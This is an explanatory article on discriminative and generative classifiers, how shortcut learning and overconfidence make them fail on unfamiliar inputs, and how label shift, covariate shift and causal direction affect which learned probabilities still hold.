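# Discriminative and generative reasoning in AI systems, and how each fails on novel inputs

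## What is the difference between assigning a label and modelling how an input arose?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email, and returns one label from a set, such as "spam" or "other". Engineers build classifiers in two main ways. A discriminative model estimates directly how probable each label is for a given input. A generative model describes the inputs themselves, such as what spam and ordinary mail look like and how common each is, and a classifier built on it infers the label from that description. This distinction comes from statistics and concerns a model's mathematics. Cognitive scientists draw a similar but wider contrast between recognising which familiar category something belongs to and working out what could have produced it.

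Both contrasts matter most when a system receives a new kind of input. A rule for separating spam from other mail contains less information than a description of each, and the rule and the description fail in different ways when the mail changes.

### The statistical distinction

In a spam filter, the input x is a message and the label y is either "spam" or "other". p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of the input given the label. A discriminative model gives p(y|x) without modelling the input. A generative model describes how inputs arise, for instance through p(x|y).

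Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* is the usual reference for these definitions. It defines a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability p(x, y), the chance of input x and label y occurring together, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. It uses "discriminative" for both models of p(y|x) and programs that map inputs straight to labels without probabilities.

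Bayes' rule follows from splitting the joint probability in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y) = p(y|x) p(x)

Dividing by p(x) gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior, p(y), is the probability of the label before the input is observed. The likelihood, p(x|y), is the probability the model assigns to the observed input under that label. The posterior, p(y|x), is the probability of the label given the input. The denominator, p(x), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the labels (Mitchell, 2017, *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*). Because p(x) is the same for every label, a classifier can find the most probable label without computing it, by picking the label with the largest product of likelihood and prior.

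Suppose that the word "refund" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of other mail, and that spam makes up 20% of all mail. Of 1,000 messages, 200 are spam, and 80 of those contain the word. The other 800 include 40 that contain it. So 120 messages contain "refund", 80 of them are spam, and a message with the word in it is spam with probability 80/120, or 0.67. In the notation above:

p(spam|refund) = (0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67

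A generative spam classifier learns how often "refund" appears in spam (0.40) and in other messages (0.05), and what fraction of all messages are spam (0.20). When a message containing "refund" arrives, it uses these three numbers to compute a 0.67 probability that the message is spam. A discriminative classifier learns the 0.67 directly, because two thirds of the training messages containing "refund" were labelled "spam". It also learns that a message without the word is spam with probability 0.14 (120 of 880). Logistic regression, the standard simple discriminative model, stores these two probabilities as a weight of 2.54 for the word and a constant of −1.85. A fixed S-shaped function converts the constant, plus the weight if the word is present, into a probability.

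The two classifiers give identical answers on this mailbox but hold different amounts of information. Suppose a second mailbox of 1,000 messages has 550 spam messages, 520 of which contain "refund", and 450 others, 260 of which contain it. A message with the word is again spam with probability 0.67 (520 of 780), and one without it with probability 0.14 (30 of 220). The same logistic regression fits both mailboxes perfectly, although "refund" is uncommon in the first and appears in most messages in the second. One can calculate the posteriors from the three generative numbers but not the reverse, because the posteriors don't include how often messages contain the word.

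*Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2023), illustrates the difference with the task of telling dogs from cats. A generative model has to learn what dogs and cats look like, well enough in principle to draw one. A discriminative model only has to learn what separates the dogs from the cats in its training pictures. If every dog in those pictures wears a collar and no cat does, it can rely on the collar alone. The collar is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

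The classic argument for the discriminative approach is the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice, quoted by Ng and Jordan, to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Describing all of spam is a much bigger job than telling spam from other mail. Mitchell calculates that with n yes-or-no features and two labels, a full table of p(x|y) has 2(2ⁿ − 1) independent entries. For 30 features that is over two billion numbers, each of which needs several training examples to estimate reliably.

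Practical generative classifiers avoid this by making assumptions about how inputs arise. Naive Bayes, the simplest of them, assumes that the features are independent once the label is known. In Mitchell's example, if you already know whether there was lightning, learning that it rained tells you nothing more about thunder. With this independence assumption, the 30 features need 60 numbers instead of two billion.

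The assumption is usually false for text, and errors in it directly affect the answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the same feature appears twice, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice. Suppose that in the first mailbox the word "claim" appears in exactly the messages that contain "refund", so it adds no information. Before seeing any words, the odds of spam are 1 to 4. "Refund" is eight times as common in spam, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Naive Bayes then multiplies by eight again for "claim" and gets 16 to 1, or 0.94. Logistic regression divides the weight between the two words and stays at 0.67. A generative classifier therefore stores more, but can also be wrong in more ways.

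How much the two approaches differ depends on the models. Ng and Jordan compare naive Bayes and logistic regression, which fit the same family of linear classifiers. Naive Bayes, the generative model, fits the joint distribution of inputs and labels, while logistic regression, the discriminative model, fits the distribution of labels given inputs. Such a pair differs only in what training optimizes. With unlimited data, the discriminative model does at least as well as the generative one. With few examples, the generative model can do better because it may approach its own final error rate sooner.

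### The wider, cognitive distinction

A spam filter can usually label a message without modelling why it was written, but many other questions depend on that kind of knowledge. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two approaches to intelligence. The pattern-recognition approach treats prediction as primary, usually for one task, and learning means finding features that go with a shared label or reward. The model-building approach gives priority to models of the world, which people use to explain what they see, imagine what could have happened but didn't, and plan.

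Psychology has older names for the corresponding kinds of inference, categorisation and abduction. *Exploring structures of inferential mechanisms through simplistic digital circuits* (Sileno and Dessalles, 2025) defines categorisation as grouping things by shared characteristics, and abduction as inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. Discriminative reasoning, in the wider sense, is close to categorisation because it reaches an answer by matching an input to one of a set of given categories. Generative reasoning reaches an answer through a model of the causes, events or motives that could have produced what is observed.

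Computer vision developed around the questions "what" and "where", meaning which objects are in an image and where they are. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) call for systems that also handle "why, how, and what if". They name five domains that these questions involve: functionality (what a thing is for), physics, intent, causality, and utility (what people prefer and what they give up to get it). They call these the "dark matter" of vision because pixels do not show them, yet they govern what the pixels look like. Some things are harder to recognise from appearance than others. A face is easy, while chairs are harder because they look so different from one another and mainly share a use. The water inside a closed kettle does not appear in the image at all.

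In one example, they derive four tasks from a photograph of a kitchen with a person, a dog, a kettle and a ketchup bottle standing on its cap.

A system could do four different things with a picture of a kitchen. The first is to label it, returning "kitchen", "kettle" and "dog", perhaps with a box drawn round each object. The second is to find a cause. The dog is well above the floor with nothing obvious beneath it, so something must be holding it up, in this case a glass table that is almost invisible in the picture. The third is to predict what happens next, which is that water will come out of the kettle. The fourth is to infer what somebody wants. Whoever stood the ketchup bottle on its cap wanted the ketchup to run down, ready for use.

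In the labelling task, the hypothesis set, meaning the answers the system can consider, is fixed before the system receives the photograph. In the other tasks, the answer may be something nobody listed, such as a table that is barely visible in the photograph. The system needs knowledge of how heavy objects behave to consider the table at all.

The boundary between the tasks is less firm than this suggests, because engineers can turn any of the four into labelling. Lake and colleagues discuss PhysNet, a network that researchers at Facebook trained to predict whether a stack of toy blocks would fall. This turned a prediction about physical events into a two-way classification. PhysNet matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes, all with two to four cubes, and it could answer no other question.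 A person who can judge the tower can also say what would happen if someone removed a block, glued two together, jogged the table, or swapped wood for lead. A simulator of falling blocks can handle each of these by changing its starting conditions, while a classifier may need new features or new training data for each. The generative style is a way of reaching answers rather than a kind of question, and its promised advantage is that one model can answer many questions, including ones that nobody foresaw.

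Lake and colleagues make the parallel argument about motives. Suppose agent A heads for a box and agent B gets in the way. A rule such as "blocking someone is hostile" would label B hostile, as people usually would. But if the box contains something harmful that A does not know about, B is protecting A. If A knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. The rule needs another exception for each variation. A model in which agents have goals and beliefs and act sensibly on them can handle each variation by changing one belief or one goal. Inverse planning, the inference of goals and beliefs from actions, formalises this idea.

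The case is good as a description of what people can do, but weaker as a claim about what machines need. Simulation models of block towers fit adults' judgements closely, and people plainly do cope with the variations. But Lake and colleagues allow that human social understanding might rest entirely on cues, and that a network with enough training examples might approximate infants' reasoning without any concept of a goal. They are also unsure whether something like PhysNet could become as flexible as a person without simulating the physics. Zhu and colleagues make a bolder claim, that the five domains stay much the same across human environments while appearances vary, so knowledge of them should carry over to new scenes. That is plausible (a switch turns on a light whatever its shape), but it supports generative reasoning only where the system's model of physics or motives is right, because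 a wrong model would carry over just as readily.

Some of the 2016 evidence is also out of date. Lake and colleagues illustrated their point with captions from a network that often named the main objects in a news photograph correctly but missed the forces at work, the people's states of mind and what had caused what. Current systems describe photographs far better, but the example still shows how a system can get every label right and misunderstand the scene.

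A system can also combine the two styles. Reasoning through a rich generative model is slow, and Lake and colleagues suggest that people speed it up with pattern recognition. A network can learn to guess the result that the slower inference would have reached. Such a network is discriminative in form, but a generative model provides its training signal.

### Where the two senses come apart

A system can fall into different categories under the statistical and cognitive distinctions, even though both use the same terms.

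A generative classifier may contain nothing about causes. The spam filter above stores the fact that 40% of spam contains "refund", but it has no representation of senders, their goals, or why the word helps them. Lake and colleagues write that "not every generative model is also causal"; a causal one has steps that resemble, at an abstract level, the way the data came about. Neural networks that produce convincing handwritten digits are far from causal in this sense, since nothing in their computation is much like moving a pen. Lake and two co-authors had earlier built a program that does represent a character as a sequence of pen strokes. After practice on five alphabets, it could learn a new character from a single example about as well as people do. People made 4% errors on the test, while the best discriminative networks, with the same practice, made 23%. The program had the right structure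 built in by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that generative models in general do better.

A discriminative model can also draw causal conclusions if its labels are causal. Lake and colleagues cite a system that learned from labelled examples to classify which of two variables causes the other. It did better than existing methods on several tests.

Language models have both generative and discriminative features. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and multiplying the next-word probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, which makes them generative models of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) observe in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that each prediction is also a classification, in which every word in the vocabulary is a class and the model sorts the text so far into one of them. When a trained model answers a question, it does so according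 to p(answer|question), which has the discriminative form. If someone shows it an email and asks whether it is spam, the probability of "yes" serves as p(y|x). The same network could also serve as a generative classifier. One would measure the probability of the email's text after the words "Here is a spam message" and again after "Here is an ordinary message", multiply each by the prior probability of its class, and compare the results. Neither procedure establishes whether the network reasons about what the sender wants, which depends on what it computes along the way.

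In everyday speech, "generative" has a third meaning. "Generative AI" refers to systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video, and the term describes only their output. Some image generators cannot compute the probability of a given picture, so they cannot be used directly in Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes is a generative model by the textbook definition, but people don't usually call a spam filter that uses it generative AI.

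### What makes an input novel

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. Distribution shift is the broader term, for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. The mailbox can change in at least five ways:

- Changed label frequencies: p(y) moves and p(x|y) stays the same. Spam grows from a fifth of the mail to half, and each kind of message reads as it did before.
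- Changed inputs: p(x) moves and p(y|x) stays the same. The step from the first mailbox above to the second is a shift of this sort.
- Changed subgroups: a kind of message that was rare within its class becomes common, such as genuine refund notices from shops in January.
- New classes: the correct label is not in the set. A filter that sorts mail into "spam" and "other" receives its first messages written to hijack an AI assistant that reads the inbox, and the office needs to tell them apart from both.
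- New rules: p(y|x) itself changes. The office decides that newsletters now count as spam, and a message that was correctly "other" last week is wrong this week.

Real changes often mix several of these shifts. A shift can also occur without any unfamiliar messages. If spam becomes more common, or the office redefines it, every email may still be of a familiar kind. New classes do bring unfamiliar messages, and they cause trouble for both discriminative and generative classifiers because the set of labels is fixed. The posteriors over those labels must add up to one, so with two labels, one of them gets a probability of at least 0.5 however strange the message is.

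## Why do classifiers trained on labels fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier trained only to predict labels can fail on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. It may rely on a shortcut, such as the collar in the dogs-and-cats example, and mislabel an ordinary dog that has no collar. Or the input may belong to none of its classes, and the classifier assigns it to one anyway, often with high confidence. Broader training data is the main remedy so far, but it has helped much more with some kinds of novelty than with others.

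### Waterbirds

Much research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the landbirds are on land and 95% of the waterbirds are on water, which leaves only 56 pictures of a waterbird on land.

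Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels a picture "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 95% of the training pictures right, and 95% of new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. Swapping land and water backgrounds in every picture lowers its accuracy to 5%. On a test set with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water, it gets 50% right. Its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy, is 0% in all three cases because it mislabels every waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the bird would have the same accuracy whatever the background.

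Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures it averaged 97.3%, weighted to match the training mix, but scored 60.0% on the worst group. It had learned something about birds, since using the background alone would score 0% on that group. Some of that knowledge may have come from earlier training on other images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained similar networks from scratch and got 32.2% on the worst group. Their generative classifiers did much better.

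The same gap appears in other tasks. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with very few blond men, Sagawa and colleagues' network averaged 94.8% at recognising blond hair but scored 41.1% on its worst group. Another network judged whether one sentence contradicts another, using data in which words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group.

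### Why training settles on the shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of error. The usual loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. In logistic regression, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its correct label. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%.

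About 4,555 of the Waterbirds training pictures have the usual background for their bird, and 240 are exceptions. Take a simple classifier with one feature for the background and one for the bird, and suppose that it learns the background faster:

1. At the start, every picture is at 50% and contributes 0.5. All the pictures push the bird weight in the right direction, with a total force of about 2,400.
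2. The background weight grows until the usual pictures reach 95% and the exceptions fall to 5%. The usual pictures now push this weight up with a force of 4,555 × 0.05 = 228, and the exceptions push it down with 240 × 0.95 = 228, so it stops growing.
3. The force on the bird weight is now 228 + 228 = 456, less than a fifth of what it was, and half of it comes from the 240 exceptions.
4. A large network can memorise the exceptions by details unique to each picture, such as an oddly shaped branch. Their loss then falls towards zero, the background weight can grow again, and almost no force remains to make the network learn about birds.

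*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the loss of this training signal. The paper describes a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that had been altered so that light intensity revealed the class. The network did not learn features such as whiskers, although these were still in the pictures.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified network with two features, strengthening one feature can reduce the trained network's response to the other. The paper also describes a small network trained on two groups of points that it could separate only by using both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of limiting overfitting did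 not change this. The effect can be useful when the dominant feature stays reliable, because the network then ignores weaker features that might lead it to overfit.

Without memorisation, exceptions would keep pushing the network towards the real feature. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), using simulated data modelled on cows and camels. Each example had a feature for the animal, a feature for the background, and random noise unique to that example. The background matched the animal in 90% of the training examples and was easier to learn. Without the noise, the classifier started with the background but had to switch to the animal to fit the exceptions. When the noise was included, the classifier used it to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the background. Bayat and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear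 classifier's answers on new examples follow the background entirely. Real networks can be less extreme, as the 60.0% on Waterbirds shows.

Preventing memorisation is not enough, however. Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights so that the network could no longer fit every training picture. It stopped fitting the exceptions to the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy on new pictures fell to 21.3%. When they kept the penalty but trained the network to reduce the loss on its worst group, that accuracy rose to 84.6%. This method requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and record which training pictures don't follow it.

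### Shortcuts when the real feature is enough

A network may use the background even when the animal is easy to recognise, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied tasks in which the real feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it. The shortcut has only two values, predicts the wrong label for some training examples, and is independent of the real feature once the label is known. Classifiers still relied on the shortcut, for two reasons.

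The geometric mechanism concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total as its answer. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent approaches this classifier if training continues long enough.

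In experiments with images of digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that larger datasets contain more hard cases. Separating all the cows and camels by shape therefore takes large weights. The max-margin classifier keeps the total smaller by using a single weight on the background to separate most of the animals, since it then needs only much smaller weights on shape to separate the few that appear against the other animal's usual background.

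Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for the whole dataset, using shape alone. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong answer. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper limit approaches zero. The result depends on larger datasets needing larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues measured but did not prove.

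The statistical mechanism comes from how often each combination of features appears in the training data. Suppose a dataset contains only cows and camels, each on grass or sand. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. If the background matches the animal with probability p, the first step changes the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1. With p = 0.95, the background weight grows by 0.9 for every 1.0 added to the animal weight. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to the animal's can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, training a thousand times longer, from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, only halves that relative influence.

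Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying images. They made two versions of a set of pictures, one with a marker that agreed with the label and one with a marker that disagreed, then copied the agreeing version until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. The copies added no new points, so the geometry of the data didn't change. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the marker than networks trained on equal numbers of each version.

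For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the shortcut has no lasting effect when neither the geometric nor the statistical imbalance is present. Harder tasks add other causes of failure, so a method that fixes one cause may leave the others. In one experiment, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint, a few had a green one, and tint was uncorrelated with animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture had the green tint.

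### Inputs that fit none of the labels

Better features do not help when the correct answer is missing from the label set. A network's last layer usually produces one score per label, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of −8 and −10 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0, which are 0.88 and 0.12. An image that matches every label poorly can therefore get the same confident answer as a clear example.

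*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured how confident image classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs. Each network had ten labels, so equal probabilities would be 10% each. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its chosen label an average probability of 99% on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 95% on photographs of the same kind, 80% on house numbers and 83% on random noise.

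They also proved that confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the training data. The proof applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the label with the highest rate gains a growing lead over the others and the network's confidence in it approaches 100%.

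For example, suppose the scores of two labels start out equal and grow by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of α. At α = 5 the gap between the scores is 1, and the leading label gets a probability of 73%. At α = 25 the gap is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. The network becomes more certain even though the input looks less like anything in the training data.

The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum value and cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the values back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

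Training networks to give every class equal probability on noise and on slightly altered noise reduced their overconfidence. For the network trained on small photographs, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 83% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy on its own task. But its average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs showing classes of object it had not been trained on.

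Some discriminative models become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score depends on how close the input is to the training examples, so all the scores approach zero far from those examples and the labels become equally probable. But the network also gives equal probabilities to a familiar image halfway between the classes, so these probabilities can't distinguish it from a very strange one. A generative model also provides a likelihood for the input, which might warn that the input is unfamiliar, but this signal has problems too.

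### How far broader training data helps

If every dog in the training pictures wears a collar, the simplest remedy is to add pictures of dogs without collars. Vision-language models take a similar approach on a huge scale. CLIP, the best-known family, learns from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. Models trained on broad data classify sketches, paintings and blurred pictures much more accurately than earlier networks trained mostly on ordinary photographs.

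Recent models that learn from images without captions have also improved. *DINOv3* (2025) compares a new model with its predecessor, DINOv2, after training a simple classifier on top of each. The new model scored 10 percentage points higher on artistic versions of familiar objects, 6 points higher on sketches and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The models differ in more than their training data, so the gains do not measure the effect of data alone.

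Broad training data may help mainly by including images similar to the test images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a web dataset of 200 million images used to train CLIP models. At least 7.9% of it, or about 16 million images, consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, the older standard training set. CLIP trained on 57 million ordinary photographs from the same source did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the full mixture. Training on similar images is a good solution for someone who needs to classify sketches, but success on sketches is then weak evidence that the model will handle a style that is rare on the web.

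*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether familiarity explains the models' progress, using six artificial distortions chosen to be rare even in web data. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people on a 16-class task. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Familiarity therefore cannot explain all of the progress.

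Accuracy still varied widely. One large model trained on web images scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures and 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered them. It scored 45.2% when small tiles of other pictures replaced the original, and 24.6% when patches of other images covered parts of the object. Further training on the distortions raised the last score to 67.4%, so the pictures still contained enough information for the model to do much better. Li, Klein and colleagues chose distortion strengths ranging from very easy to nearly impossible, so the comparison with people is more informative than the absolute scores.

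Shortcuts have proved more persistent. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture contains two possible shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.41. The correlation with parameter count was only 0.05, although larger models were clearly better on ImageNet.

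ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on that group. All the models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Sarridis and colleagues also argue that carefully selecting training data helps. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, and the researchers attribute the whole difference to curation. Their other results make that doubtful, because models trained on an unfiltered pool of about a billion images and models trained on a filtered set of the same size both averaged 62.0%. The evidence that more data helps is stronger than the evidence that filtering in general helps, and the selection method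 probably matters.

Some errors that seem to come from shortcuts have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examines CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimals, a benchmark that shows animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and finds that many errors blamed on the background came from unusual viewpoints, changes in size, or confusion between similar species. This objection is weaker for UrbanCars and Waterbirds, because their makers pasted the objects onto chosen backgrounds.

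Vision-language models also let a user add a new class just by writing a description. The standard procedure still chooses the closest description on the list, so a model given only the UrbanCars descriptions would classify a photograph of a teapot as a city car or a country car.

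## Which learned probabilities still hold when conditions change?

A classifier keeps working after a shift if the probabilities it learned still hold. A discriminative model relies on p(y|x), and a generative classifier relies on p(x|y) and the prior p(y). Many shifts change only some of these, and which ones change depends largely on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

### When spam becomes more common

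In the first mailbox, 20% of the mail was spam, and "refund" appeared in 40% of spam and 5% of other mail, so a message containing the word had a 0.67 probability of being spam. Suppose spam rises to 50% of the mail while p(x|y) stays the same, a change called label shift. Of 1,000 messages, 500 are now spam, and 200 of those contain "refund", as do 25 of the other 500. The probability of spam is now 200/225, or 0.89, for a message with the word and 300/775, or 0.39, for a message without it.

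The generative classifier's owner only has to replace the old prior of 0.20 with 0.50, and Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities. The discriminative classifier stores only the old probabilities, 0.67 and 0.14, which are both now too low.

The owner of the discriminative classifier can correct it by rescaling its odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds of spam were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 1, so the odds of spam quadruple for every message. For a message with "refund", they rise from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. For a message without it, they rise from 3 to 19 to 12 to 19, a probability of 0.39. In logistic regression, the correction adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the constant, which goes from −1.85 to −0.46, while the weight on "refund" stays at 2.54.

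If nobody has counted the spam, its new frequency can be estimated from unlabelled mail. When a share s of the mail is spam, the share of messages containing "refund" is 0.40s + 0.05(1 − s), so if 22.5% of the new messages contain the word, s must be 0.50. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) describes this kind of inference, which works as long as no two label frequencies would produce the same mix of inputs. A generative classifier already stores the 0.40 and the 0.05, while anyone using a discriminative classifier would have to measure them from labelled mail. The generative style is therefore more convenient under label shift, but both styles can reach the right answer.

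### When spammers change their wording

Now suppose spammers find out about the filter and use "refund" in only 2% of their messages. Half the mail is still spam. Out of 1,000 messages, 35 contain the word and 10 of those are spam, so the correct probability is 0.29. The generative classifier still gives 0.89 because it uses the old probability of 0.40 for "refund" in spam. The corrected discriminative classifier also gives 0.89.

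Both classifiers label those 35 messages "spam" and everything else "other". They catch 10 of the 500 spam messages and get 485 of the 1,000 labels right, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. Before the spammers changed their wording, the same rule got 675 right.

The method for estimating the amount of spam fails too. When the word appears in 3.5% of the mail, the equation gives a spam share of −4%. This is impossible, so the owner can at least tell that something else has changed. If the spammers had cut the word to only 10% of their messages, it would have appeared in 7.5% of the mail, and the equation would have given a plausible but badly wrong estimate of 7% spam.

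### When the input causes the label

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Suppose frost kills the tomato plants in 60% of the gardens it reaches, and other causes kill them in 5% of the gardens without frost. A program uses the presence of frost (x) to predict whether a garden will lose its plants (y). In a mild year, 100 gardens out of 1,000 have frost. Of these, 60 lose their plants, along with 45 of the other 900. In a harsh year, 500 gardens have frost. Of these, 300 lose their plants, along with 25 of the other 500.

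A discriminative model trained in the mild year needs no correction, because the probabilities 0.60 and 0.05 are still correct. But p(x|y) has changed. Among the gardens that lost their plants, the share with frost rose from 57% (60 of 105) to 92% (300 of 325).

A generative classifier trained in the mild year also gives a garden with frost a 0.60 chance of losing its plants, if it is left unchanged. But its owner might notice that total losses have risen from 10.5% to 32.5% and update the prior. The same kind of update corrected the spam filter, but here it wrongly raises the estimate to 0.86, although frost is no deadlier than before.

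The right correction depends on whether the label produces the input or the input produces the label. The training data alone don't show which, because the frequencies of input-label pairs are generally consistent with either causal direction. Even a perfect generative model of p(x, y) therefore lacks this information.

### The direction of cause

Schölkopf and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the mechanism that produces an effect from its cause is independent of how often each cause occurs. A change in p(cause) is then no reason to expect a change in p(effect|cause). But p(cause|effect) depends on both and will usually change when either does.

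In causal prediction, a model predicts an effect y from its cause x, and p(y|x) should carry over to new conditions. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting splicing patterns from genetic sequences. In splicing, a cell cuts and rejoins genetic material. Species differ in their sequences, but evolution may have left the basic splicing machinery much the same.

Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause, y, from its effect, x, and here p(x|y) should still hold when conditions change. Reading handwritten digits is an example. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image. If 7s become more common, they still look the same, but an ambiguous squiggle is now more likely to be a 7. For such tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling p(x|y) and applying Bayes' rule. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many machine-learning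 classifiers solve anticausal problems, so this recommendation would favour generative classifiers quite often.

One limit of the rule is that a model's estimate of p(y|x) may not carry over even if the true p(y|x) does. Training on finite data favours simple functions that fit well where inputs were common, but these can fit poorly where inputs were rare. A program whose training data included only three gardens with frost would have an unreliable estimate for the harsh year.

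The rule for anticausal tasks also depends on the input's other causes keeping the same relationship to the label. In Waterbirds, both the bird and the background affect the picture. If waterbirds appear on land more often, p(x|y) changes even though each bird looks the same. The generative classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak did better on that dataset, but a stable p(x|y) cannot be the reason.

Independence is more plausible for natural processes than for human behavior. Splicing works the same way whether or not anyone is predicting it, but spammers change their wording to evade filters.

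*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* tests one consequence of the assumption, though it proves no theorems. If p(x) carries no information about p(y|x) in causal tasks, extra unlabelled inputs should not help in those tasks, but they may help in anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues re-analysed other researchers' published results on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they classed as anticausal (p = 0.016) and made little difference on the nine they classed as causal (p = 0.65). They classed the datasets by judgement, but did so before looking at the results. With seven datasets, 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can produce. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks. These comparisons support the asymmetry between cause and effect, but they measure the value of unlabelled data, not accuracy after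 a shift.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In the examples so far, someone outside the system had to know what had changed and choose the right correction. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that copes with a wide range of changes by itself must have learned an approximate causal model.

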